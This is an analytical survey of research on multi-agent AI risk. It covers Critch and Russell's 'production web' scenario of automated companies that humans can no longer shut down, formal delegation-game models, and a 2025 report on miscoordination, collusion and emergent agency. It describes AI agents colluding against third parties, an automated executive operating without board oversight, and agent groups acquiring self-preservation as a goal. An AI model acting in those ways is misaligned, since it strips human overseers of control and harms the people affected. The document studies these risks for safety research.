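The oversight problem is closer to a research problem. Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to monitor the "algorithmic economy", the worldwide behaviour and effects of algorithms, and to assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. They leave open whether reports should go to the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body. Unlike the regulatory problem, this one has a defined failure, losing the ability to shut the system down, but it still lacks a quantity to measure. An overseer could estimate each year how many days a city could feed itself if its automated logistics companies stopped. A policy that kept this number above an agreed minimum would count as progress, though the number would not measure whether the companies would resist a shutdown. The monitoring methods sought in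 the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call could help with part of this work.

For the technical problem, Critch and Russell call for a new discipline that would combine control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory to analyse the social setting in which algorithms operate. Their proposed first step, simplified mathematical models of that setting, is more promising than the call for a discipline, which does not give researchers a specific question to answer. They suggest that a model of the world economy might contain the production web as one part, but they did not build one. They refer readers to Type 4 for small-scale examples, but there they discuss auditing and interpretability and give no mathematical model.

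Critch and Russell do pose a proper research problem elsewhere in the paper, about mediation. Alice can see the goal of a video game but has no controller, while Bob has the controller but cannot see the goal. An AI assistant called Medi suggests messages that Alice can send to Bob without losing points, but the team loses points when she writes her own. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus the points deducted for Alice's writing. The problem meets every requirement of the yardstick, including a way to tell whether Medi has improved. The game appears under Type 6, as a step towards AI that could help countries negotiate peace. Critch and Russell could have written a similar game for the production web, about automated traders that gradually stop buying from people, but they did not. Their call for a formal account of multi/multi delegation, in which many AI systems serve many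 people at once, takes up one short paragraph.

### The story in later taxonomies

People compiling taxonomies soon drew on the retelling. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into a common scheme. *TASRA* was one of four key papers they used to check whether their literature search had found the documents it should. They also included risks from *TASRA*, but little of the production web remained after the sorting.

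Slattery and colleagues placed the risks from *TASRA* in four of their 24 subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They put none under loss of human agency or under multi-agent risks. The multi-agent subdomain includes selection pressures, and only 7% of the documents covered it. They probably placed diffusion of responsibility under governance failure or competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics would be a poor fit, because they define it as a race among AI developers or states, whereas in the production web the pressure falls on every company that could use AI.

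Slattery and colleagues also coded who causes each risk: humans, AI systems, or "other" where the cause lies in their interaction or is unclear. They attributed risks from *TASRA* to humans and to AI systems but coded none as "other", although *TASRA*'s first type of risk consists of harms for which nobody in particular is accountable. These codes are limited evidence because a single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users would classify risks reliably.

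In their descriptions of the subdomains, Slattery and colleagues cite the paper for terrorism, lab leaks, addictive products, and side effects such as pollution that profit-seeking developers might tolerate. They compare those developers to the fossil fuel industry, which may come from the passage that leads up to Story 1b, but they leave out that passage's point that oil companies are hard to shut down. They do include one part of the mechanism, the idea that organisations may hand control to AI to stay competitive, but they credit it to a 2022 work by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

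Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used even less of the story in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 86 documents, not including *TASRA*, and listed 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. They did consult *TASRA* when choosing search terms, and described it as a taxonomy based on accountability. One of their 50 sources is the difficulty of assigning blame for harm when many actors develop and deploy AI. This difficulty is minor in the production web, because the companies would keep trading even if a court had named everyone responsible.

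Uuk and colleagues adopted the European Union AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties such risks to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act's examples of systemic risk include the effects of interaction and chain reactions. But a regulator who begins with the most capable models could miss a production web that runs on many less capable ones.

They come closest to the story in their introduction, where they mention "runaway hyper-capitalism", in which companies run largely by AI compete beyond human control. They credit the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote about it in 2023, and do not connect it with Critch. Their category of economic risks covers jobs, inequality, financial instability and the exploitation of workers, but not companies that no longer need people.

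## Formal models of many people delegating to many AI systems

Nine months before the stories appeared, Critch and Krueger's ARCHES described the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and distinguished four cases, each named with the number of people first. In single/single delegation, one person or institution hands a task to one AI system. In single/multi delegation, one person or institution uses several systems, and in multi/single delegation, several people or institutions share one system. Multi/multi delegation involves many of both, as the production web does. Critch and Russell later wanted a formal account of this last case.

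Critch and Krueger preferred the word "delegation" because "alignment" becomes harder to define as the number of people and systems grows. Aligning one system with one person has a fairly clear meaning, but aligning a group of systems could mean that each serves its own user or that all of them together serve everybody, and a group could do the first without the second. Institutions also make it harder to count the stakeholders. Critch and Krueger treat a company as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like one person, but they leave open when a company is that united. The companies in the production web probably qualify when they first buy the management assistant, but it is less clear that they still do once their board members cannot tell whom the companies serve.

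Critch and Krueger did not expect single/single delegation to last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may quarrel over how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while rival research groups try to build their own. Research on making one system serve one person could therefore do harm if companies release many such systems before anyone understands how they interact. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that half of all people could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but if polluting industries sped up most, they could quickly wreck the environment.

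They also gave the case for optimism. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, and perhaps people will coordinate their use of AI just as well without special technical tools. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view is right, but they argued that researchers should work out the technical details of multi/multi delegation before the world needs them.

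One of their scenarios is recognisably an early production web. Idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Other such corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. If the corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, people have nothing left to trade, and the corporations' resource use and waste endanger human life. Critch and Krueger call for coordination mechanisms that keep people, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant. The four cases alone do not help much with designing such mechanisms, because they specify how many parties there are but not what each stands to gain.

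### One robot and many people

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, modelled the multi/single case, in which several people delegate to one AI system. They started from the assistance game, in which a robot helps one person and learns what that person wants from their behaviour. Because the two share a goal, the person benefits from showing the robot their true preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people with different preferences, and the robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person still wants the best result for themselves, so each has a motive to mislead the robot.

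Suppose two people share an office, and a robot sets the temperature to the average of what they choose while it watches. One wants 20 degrees and the other 24. If the first sets the dial to 16 and the second sets it to 24, the robot chooses 20. Fickinger and colleagues found that a standard method of learning from demonstrations can be manipulated by the same kind of exaggeration, and they wrote a program that works out how a person should mislead it. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies, roughly, that when people care little about the demonstrations themselves, every rule for the robot has this problem unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

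That December, Critch joined the project for a second paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020). Its main result depends on demonstrations having consequences of their own. Let β be how much people care about the direct results of their demonstration compared with what the robot does later, and let rewards be whole numbers from 0 to *M*. In the simplest case, each person makes one choice and has one favourite. Anyone who shows the robot something other than their favourite loses at least β and can gain at most *M* from the robot's behaviour. If β is greater than *M*, each person therefore does best by demonstrating honestly, whatever the others do and whatever rule the robot follows.

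This is a demanding condition. With rewards from 0 to 10, people would have to care more than ten times as much about their own demonstration as about everything the robot does afterwards. The July paper points out that the condition becomes harder to meet the more often the robot acts. Smaller values of β still help. When three people vote on three options, a third of all possible preferences give a voter reason to adapt to the other votes if β is 0, but only a ninth do if β is 1. Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist comments within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such posts would have had consequences for the people writing them.

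The result is less reassuring for the production web. In the 2023 retelling, the companies' software learns its goals by imitating business leaders at work. The leaders' decisions have serious consequences for them, so by this standard their demonstrations should be fairly honest, but only about what a manager chooses under competition. If a manager cuts safety checks because a rival has, her demonstration doesn't reveal that she would gladly keep them if the rival did too. The robot in these games also has no rivals, and it pursues everyone's combined welfare from the start, which no company in the stories does.

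### Can companies aligned with their shareholders build a production web?

The multi/multi case is harder to separate from ordinary alignment, as a long dispute in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* showed. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, asked at what point a company aligned with its shareholders would act against them. Such a company would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. He accepted that competition makes companies produce and invest heavily, but argued that it does not determine how they use the proceeds. He saw no reason why an aligned company would not eventually spend them on what its shareholders want. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines should work as hard to secure them as to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive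 would not simply tell the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board would already have given up such meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a bargain. On this account, the machines and their owners easily agree on simple goals such as production, but not on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values.

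Christiano considered this chief executive plainly misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1. A system that gets each decision right with a probability of 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right.

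This disagreement is partly about words. The chief executive follows the board's instructions but not its deeper interests, and the two men disagreed about which of these matters for alignment. Another reader more usefully asked how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition makes the board skip even that small correction. If a correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the software itself is the problem.

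Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how strong the pressure is. Christiano thought caring about people costs a company very little. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one investor saves 95%, the investor's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch answered with a story about two rival cultures. A group within one of them puts efficiency ahead of human values, too gradually to alarm anyone, until that culture is strong enough to threaten the other, which then has to imitate it. He thought advantages too small to provoke regulators could still add up. He didn't estimate their size, but he put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures this century at 10%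 or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

Other readers sided mostly with Christiano. One argued that a few powers are strong enough to force a slowdown, and that they have been willing to invade small countries over much less than human extinction. This reader added that if these powers had honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time, and that they are few enough to reach an agreement. Another said people could leave the design of cooperative AI to systems that already served their users well. Critch did not accept any of this as a reason to neglect the bargaining problem. He expected technology companies to work hard anyway on making their products do what customers want, and thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can restrain each other.

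Both sides could be right, as a simple calculation that neither used shows. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies gains 1 by dropping its check-ins, but that each company that does so makes the shareholders of every company, including its own, lose 0.01. Whatever the others do, a single company is 0.99 better off without check-ins, so an agent that shared its shareholders' preferences exactly would drop them. If all 1,000 do so, each gains 1 and loses 10. But a government acting on behalf of 200 of the companies would forbid it, because if those 200 dropped their check-ins, they would together gain 200 and lose 400 as a result. If the companies were divided into ten equal blocs, each bloc would break even by letting its companies drop check-ins, and with fewer than ten equal blocs, each would do better to forbid it. Whether alignment is enough then depends on how many parties decide independently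 and how much of the damage falls on their own people. Neither Critch nor his critics estimated either quantity for any industry.

### Two cars and a traffic jam

Three years later, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), from the University of Oxford, presented the most complete formal model of multi/multi delegation in this literature in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They aimed to separate the questions that had been mixed together in the dispute, though they did not mention the dispute itself.

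A delegation game is a triple *D* = (*S*, *u*, *û*), where *S* contains the strategies open to the agents, *u* gives the agents' payoffs, and *û* gives the payoffs of the principals, the people the agents serve. Every principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. There are therefore two games with the same moves, one with payoffs *u* and the other with payoffs *û*. The agents play according to *u*, and their moves also determine the principals' payoffs.

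In their running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, route A, and a seafront road, route B. A car gets 6 on route A and 2 on route B. If both take the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. The payoffs, with the first car's listed first, are:

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

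Passengers' preferences may differ from their cars', but suppose here that they are the same. If the other car takes route A, a car gets a payoff of 3 on A and 2 on B. If the other takes B, it gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Route A is better either way, so both cars take it, and welfare, the average payoff, is 3. Welfare would be 4 if they took different routes.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control, which concerns each agent and its principal, from cooperation among the agents. They divide each into alignment and capability, giving four measures that run from 0 to 1.

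Individual alignment measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Payoffs have no natural unit, so the two sets are first put on a common scale, by subtracting a constant such as the average and dividing by their overall size. If *d* is the distance between the rescaled payoffs, individual alignment is

IA = 1 − *d*/2.

It is 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. Both cars score 1.

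Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do. It is 1 if the agent responds as well as possible, and 0 if it responds as badly as possible. When the other car is on route A, a car that chooses its route by coin toss averages 2.5, halfway between its best result of 3 and its worst of 2, so its individual capability is 0.5. The two cars in the example always choose the better route, so each has an individual capability of 1.

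Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to one another. If *dᵢ* is the distance between agent *i*'s rescaled payoffs and a similarly rescaled measure of the whole group's welfare, and *mᵢ* is the size of the agent's payoffs before rescaling, then

CA = 1 − Σ *mᵢdᵢ* / Σ *mᵢ*.

Agents with stronger preferences count for more. With the ordinary geometric distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the cars score about 0.35. They agree that both taking route B would be the worst result, but each prefers the other to take the seafront.

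Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome such differences. Let *w*₀ be the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Let *w*ₑ be the welfare of the worst equilibrium when agents may also make mistakes of the size that their individual capabilities allow, and let *w*ₘₐₓ be the highest welfare possible. Collective capability is the largest CC for which the agents achieve at least

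*w*ₑ + CC × (*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*₀).

The cars make no mistakes, so *w*ₑ and *w*₀ are both 3, and *w*ₘₐₓ is 4. When both take route A, their collective capability is 0. If they could agree to split up according to a coin toss that both can see, it would be 1. The measure is the same whether agents coordinate through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, which makes it convenient for scoring the remedies in the agenda of Dafoe and colleagues.

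### How much can go wrong with loyal agents?

In their Lemma 2, Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control can coexist with almost the worst possible result. For any *x* greater than 0, however small, there is a game with two agents and two actions each in which every agent has perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability, there is only one equilibrium, and the welfare lost there satisfies

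(*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*) / (*w*₊ − *w*₋) = 1 − *x*.

Here *w* is the welfare in that equilibrium, *w*₊ is what welfare would be if everyone got their own best result at once, and *w*₋ is what it would be if everyone got their own worst result at once.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to automate, each firm loses 1 when both fail to cooperate, which is half of the payoff range from −0.5 to 1.5. In another version of the game, each player gets 100 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 101 and the other player gets −1. Each player is still better off defecting, but only by 1. When both defect, each gets 100 less than if both had cooperated, a loss of about 98% of the 102-point payoff range.

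Lemma 2 supports the general claim in Critch's reply to Christiano, that failure can come from the interaction between AI systems even when each one serves its user. It does not show that a production web is such a case, or that such cases are common. Christiano could accept that loyal agents can end up in a trap, because his objection requires only that companies as well informed as those in the stories would not stay in one while their shareholders died. Settling that question would require specifying the payoffs in the production web.

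Improving cooperation without control is not enough either. Even if every agent is perfectly capable, and the agents collectively get the best result by their own standards, their principals may not get the best result by theirs. Suppose the first passenger is rushing to hospital, so that every payoff matters ten times as much to her. Her car still ranks every outcome as she does, so individual alignment is still 1. By the cars' standards, the collective result is equally good whichever of them gets the motorway, but the passengers' average payoff is 31 if she gets it and 13 if she does not. Sourbut and colleagues regard this as a question of fairness, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give each principal.

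Their Theorem 1 combines these sources of loss. In slightly simplified notation, if *L* is the difference between the highest average welfare the principals could have had and what they actually get, then

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*₀)] + *R*.

Here *n* is the number of principals, *sᵢ* is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The first term is the most that principals can lose from their agents' misalignment. The square brackets contain the agents' losses from their own mistakes and from failing to cooperate. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. *R* covers cases like the hospital trip, where the agents weigh people differently than the principals' welfare does. With a suitable *r*, *R* is zero if every agent needs the same conversion factor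 or if all agents have the same preferences.

For the two cars with equally hurried passengers, the first term is 0, *r* is 1, nobody makes mistakes and *R* is 0. That leaves (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals the loss from the traffic jam. Collective alignment instead limits the gap between the best possible outcome and one in which everyone gets their way. For the cars, that gap is 6 − 4 = 2. Better cooperation cannot close it, because only one car can have the motorway to itself.

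The theorem also bears on Critch's warning about numbers close to 1. Under the bound, slight misalignment can do only slight damage in proportion to what is at stake, but slight incompetence can do much more. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for mistakes of any given size, there are games in which perfectly rational agents would reach the ideal result but agents who make such mistakes can end up close to the worst one. Critch was concerned with small departures that accumulate over a million decisions. To apply the theorem to his case, one would have to treat the whole sequence as a single game, with the strength of the principals' preferences reflecting everything at stake over the sequence.

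### What the experiments measured

Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they varied one of the four measures at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes consistent with the chosen measures, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with other fixed values, but the theoretical bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed values were low.

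These experiments mainly confirm that the mathematics works as expected. The games were random payoff tables rather than models of traffic or trade, and no trained AI system took part. The agents also could not randomise their choices, because there is no practical way to find all the relevant equilibria when they can.

In the second set of experiments, Sourbut and colleagues tested how well an observer could estimate the measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs, which is closer to what a regulator would face. They used 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes each. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who sees what principals and agents get from the same outcomes can compare their preferences directly. To judge capability, the observer must also know what the agents could have achieved, and agents who always behave the same way may never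 show it. Sourbut and colleagues had to assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Even then, their method gives only an upper limit on capability.

An overseer of a production web would have trouble with both assumptions. Nobody can easily watch an automated supplier act alone if it trades only with other automated companies. Negative payoffs matter too, because in the stories people lose what they need to live. The overseer would also need to know the agents' payoffs, which are hidden in the companies' large, opaque networks of parameters.

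### Adding a bystander

The main difficulty in applying the model to the stories is that it counts only the principals' welfare. The following addition is this reference's, not Sourbut and colleagues'. Suppose somebody lives beside the motorway and loses 5 whenever both cars take route A. The cars still take it, because their payoffs have not changed. The principals' welfare is still 3, the best possible is still 4, and all four measures stay the same. But the total for all three people has fallen from 6 to 1.

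In this version, better cooperation would at least help the bystander, since the cars would split up. But if the house were on the seafront and its owner lost 5 whenever any car took route B, cooperation between the cars would raise collective capability from 0 to 1 and measured welfare from 3 to 4, while lowering the total for all three people from 6 to 3. The automated companies in the stories are more like these cars than like the players in Lemma 2, because they trade smoothly with each other for years while the people who lose most have no part in the trades.

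The model can include the bystander as a third principal whose agent has only one possible move and so cannot affect anything. In the motorway version, average welfare is then 1/3 when both cars take route A and 8/3 when they split up, and the harm appears in the bound. Choosing whom to count is therefore harder than the mathematics. Someone who modelled the production web with shareholders as the only principals could find excellent control and cooperation up to the point where customers could no longer buy food. Adding every customer as a principal would avoid this, but the customers' position could improve only if they had agents able to help them.

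### How close is this to the production web?

Delegation games meet the first section's standard for a research problem. They specify a system, define failure as a loss of welfare for the principals, provide quantities to measure, and make clear that better estimates or higher scores would be progress. They also supply much of the formal account that Critch and Russell asked for a year earlier.

The models are not a formal version of the stories, however. Sourbut and colleagues cite the cooperative AI agenda for the idea of a cooperation problem and a book by Russell for the idea of a control problem, but their references do not include ARCHES, the 2021 stories or the 2023 retelling. Their use of the word "delegation" is not evidence of borrowing, because economists have studied principals and agents for decades, and the paper cites work on strategic delegation from 1985. Sourbut and colleagues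 thank Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer for discussions, so ideas may have reached them in conversation. Judging by the paper, they came to multi/multi delegation through game theory and cooperative AI, and would have had a reason to study it even if Critch had never written about automated companies.

The model also leaves out two defining features of a production web, the turnover of companies and the supply links between them. Its set of agents is fixed, so no new company can enter and no slow one can go bankrupt. Competitive pressure can still appear in the payoffs, as it did in the calculation with 1,000 companies, but it cannot change which agents remain. Without supply links, the model cannot represent an agent that stops needing people. Critch's stories depend on these changes, because companies that still need human workers or customers have a reason to keep them alive.

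Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending their model by letting the principals act and by dropping the rule that each has exactly one agent. Economists have a long-standing theory of principals who affect one another, and *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) gives an example in which their choices are unstable. Two principals each choose A, B or C after receiving a report. If the second always chooses C, the first does best to choose A or B according to its report. The second then does best to follow its reports as well. But if there is any chance that the second will choose A or B, the first can no longer rely on a rule that rewards honest reports, so it chooses C. The second then chooses C too, and the cycle starts again. No pair of exact rules is stable, although a 1982 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson guarantees a weaker kind of equilibrium when there are finitely many possible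 reports and decisions.

Countries that demand reports from automated companies could end up in a similar cycle if one country's rules affect whether companies elsewhere have reason to report honestly. This weakness would differ from the one in Critch's story about strict and lax regulators, where the strict countries lose business. Researchers could compare the two by including governments as players in a delegation game.

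The market simulation from the first section would fill some of these gaps if companies that earned too little dropped out, and if the people were also principals, with payoffs that depended on whether they could still buy what they need. Researchers could then hold individual alignment at 1 and see whether the remaining companies still stopped buying from people. If the companies never stopped in any plausible version, Christiano's objection would look much stronger. If they regularly stopped, researchers could lower the competitive pressure until this no longer happened, to get a first estimate of the "tolerable level" that Critch left undefined.

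## The 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

Lewis Hammond, one of the researchers behind delegation games, next led a much broader study of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies risks that arise only when several agents interact, or that become much harder to manage when they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation published it in February 2025 as its first technical report. According to its announcement, *New Report* (2025), the report was meant to provide a foundation for further research and for policymakers.

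The report has 44 authors, several of whom had already shaped cooperative AI. Jesse Clifton, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld had written earlier agendas, and Edward Hughes, Kate Larson and Joel Leibo had worked on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Jan Kulveit, who led the part on emergent agency, also co-wrote the 2025 account of gradual disempowerment. Critch is neither an author nor thanked in the report. With so many authors, each one may not agree with every claim.

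### Three ways for agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination happens when agents fail to achieve an objective they share. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

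Conflict happens when objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning another outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their examples include wars, lawsuits, the depletion of a shared resource and governments that undercut each other's laws.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems that usually harms someone else. The standard example is firms that keep prices high together. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" predicts that miscoordination will become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but that conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing selfish or unwelcome goals.

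Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. One is information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not. Another is network effects, where a small change in one part of a network can alter the behaviour of the whole. The others are selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security weaknesses that arise when agents interact. Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that its items never overlap.

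The report's discussion of commitment resembles Critch's flash war, in which countries deter each other with automated threats. Unlike the production web, the flash war has historical cases to draw on. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is credible because it is hard to call off, which also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues add a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

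### Selection pressures

Selection pressures make some kinds of agent more common than others. The most obvious source is training, but developers, customers and regulators also contribute when they decide which systems to copy, buy or ban. Hammond and colleagues worry that competition will favour aggression, deceit or spite, especially if developers judge agents by how they perform relative to others, because an agent then gains when others do badly. Training on human data can also give agents unhelpful habits, such as mistakenly assuming that one side in a negotiation can only win what the other loses. Agents that keep exploiting each other's weaknesses may also develop skills that nobody intended.

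This resembles the pressure in the stories, but Hammond and colleagues focus mainly on how it changes individual AI agents, while in the production web it changes companies. They distinguish their approach from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks, which they describe as mostly limited to competitive pressure on firms and states. They also distinguish selection from competition, because agents can compete even when none of them can adapt. Critch's control loop needs both, because if slow companies lost business but never automated, shrank or closed, competition would make them poorer without bringing a production web any closer.

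"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" recommends that researchers use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. This could help with the "tolerable level" of competitive pressure that Critch left undefined. An important quantity in the field is the intensity of selection, which measures how quickly agents adopt others' successful behaviour. Researchers can estimate it from data, although an estimate usually holds only for one population and setting.

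Hammond and colleagues do not apply this to companies, but a formula that is common in the field shows how one might. Suppose a company with profit *a* compares itself with a company with profit *b*, and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*b* − *a*))),

where β is the intensity of selection. A company with human managers earns 1 less than an automated rival. If β is 0.1, it automates after about 52% of such comparisons, while the rival would bring back human managers after about 48% of them, so automation gains ground slowly. If β is 3, the figures are about 95% and 5%. A tolerable level could then be a value of β low enough for regulators to notice the change and respond to it.

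### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle into stable behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent under modest conditions, but when several agents with different interests use it, they can cycle between strategies indefinitely. Theoretical work suggests that chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, becomes more common as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems.

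The report's main historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to roughly eight times its level at the same time the day before, because of programs that buy and sell much faster than people can. In the main text, Hammond and colleagues describe the crash as a feedback loop between these programs. They are more careful in their detailed case study, where they cite later research which concluded that the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

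"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes speed as the distinctive feature of such crashes. Competition forces firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so people have little time to react when something goes wrong. The companies in the production web give up human managers under the same pressure. For trading, however, regulators have specific remedies. They can require an automatic pause when prices move too far, limit how often agents update their strategies, or limit how many agents may interact at once. A temporary halt in trading was part of the response to the 2010 crash.

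### Emergent agency

Hammond and colleagues describe emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Their example is a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could build. Separate AI tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. Moderation programs on a social network might gradually shift users' political views, even if each is designed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

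"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict the group's behaviour. This makes it easier to reconcile emergent agency with Critch's warning against treating a control loop as an agent. An observer could say that a production web "wants" to survive if that helped to predict how the companies would replace a lost supplier or protect their facilities. But ordinary supply and demand might predict the same things, since any company that loses a supplier looks for another. A collective goal would be a more useful idea if the companies also sacrificed their own interests for the network.

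The report comes closest to describing a production web in a remark about monitoring groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on each other so much that self-preservation becomes a goal of the group. The companies in the stories also depend on each other, and their facilities become too well defended to shut down. However, the remark is about agents carrying out a task and does not cover trade, customers or the resources people need.

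"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" acknowledges that this part is speculative. Of the ten failure modes and risk factors, this is the only one without its own case study, because its authors knew of no clearly risky example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The report does mention a swarm of simple robots, inspired by termites, that can build large structures without central coordination.

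"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" offers no practical way to measure emergent agency. It cites the delegation-games paper, which Hammond co-wrote, for one method of measuring collective capability and alignment separately from those of individuals. But it acknowledges that such methods need a lot of computation and have not yet proved useful on real systems.

### Who is accountable?

Hammond and colleagues suggest that something like the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency may leave it to the others to help, could occur when several AI systems make a decision together. It may be impossible to trace any resulting harm to one system, especially if the harm results from behaviour that emerges only in the group. The researchers call for ways to divide credit, blame and responsibility among the systems, and hope these will give the systems a reason to avoid causing harm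 jointly.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" discusses the responsibility of people and companies separately, as a question of legal liability. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, a court might hold neither liable. If several agents caused the harm, the court must also decide how to divide the liability. One existing doctrine, joint and several liability, lets the injured person recover all the damages from any one of those responsible.

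This could give automated companies a reason to check how their trading partners affect people, but only while courts can still enforce judgments. Someone would also have to show that a company's conduct contributed to the damage, which is easier for a polluted river than for a gradual loss of control over an economy. On this point, Hammond and colleagues cite research on bystanders and on how to assign blame within groups, but not Critch and Russell, who had built their taxonomy around accountability two years earlier.

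### What they cite from Critch

The reference list has three entries with Critch as first author: ARCHES, *TASRA* and a 2022 paper on agents that can read each other's source code. It does not include the 2021 stories, and the main text never uses the terms "production web" or "robust agent-agnostic process". The stories' informality alone cannot explain the omission, because Hammond and colleagues cite posts from the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, and a message on Twitter.

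"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" cites ARCHES in its introduction for the claim that aligning agents with different people or organisations will not prevent conflict if those people or organisations have diverging interests. It cites four other works for the same claim, including the 2020 cooperative AI agenda and the delegation-games paper. Later, it cites ARCHES again, among several sources, for the stronger claim that even capable, aligned agents with nearly the same objectives can produce disastrous results.

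For example, suppose two agents each get 100 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose B, both choose B and get 1 instead of 100, although they want the same thing. Better communication would solve this problem, but the companies in the production web already communicate very well.

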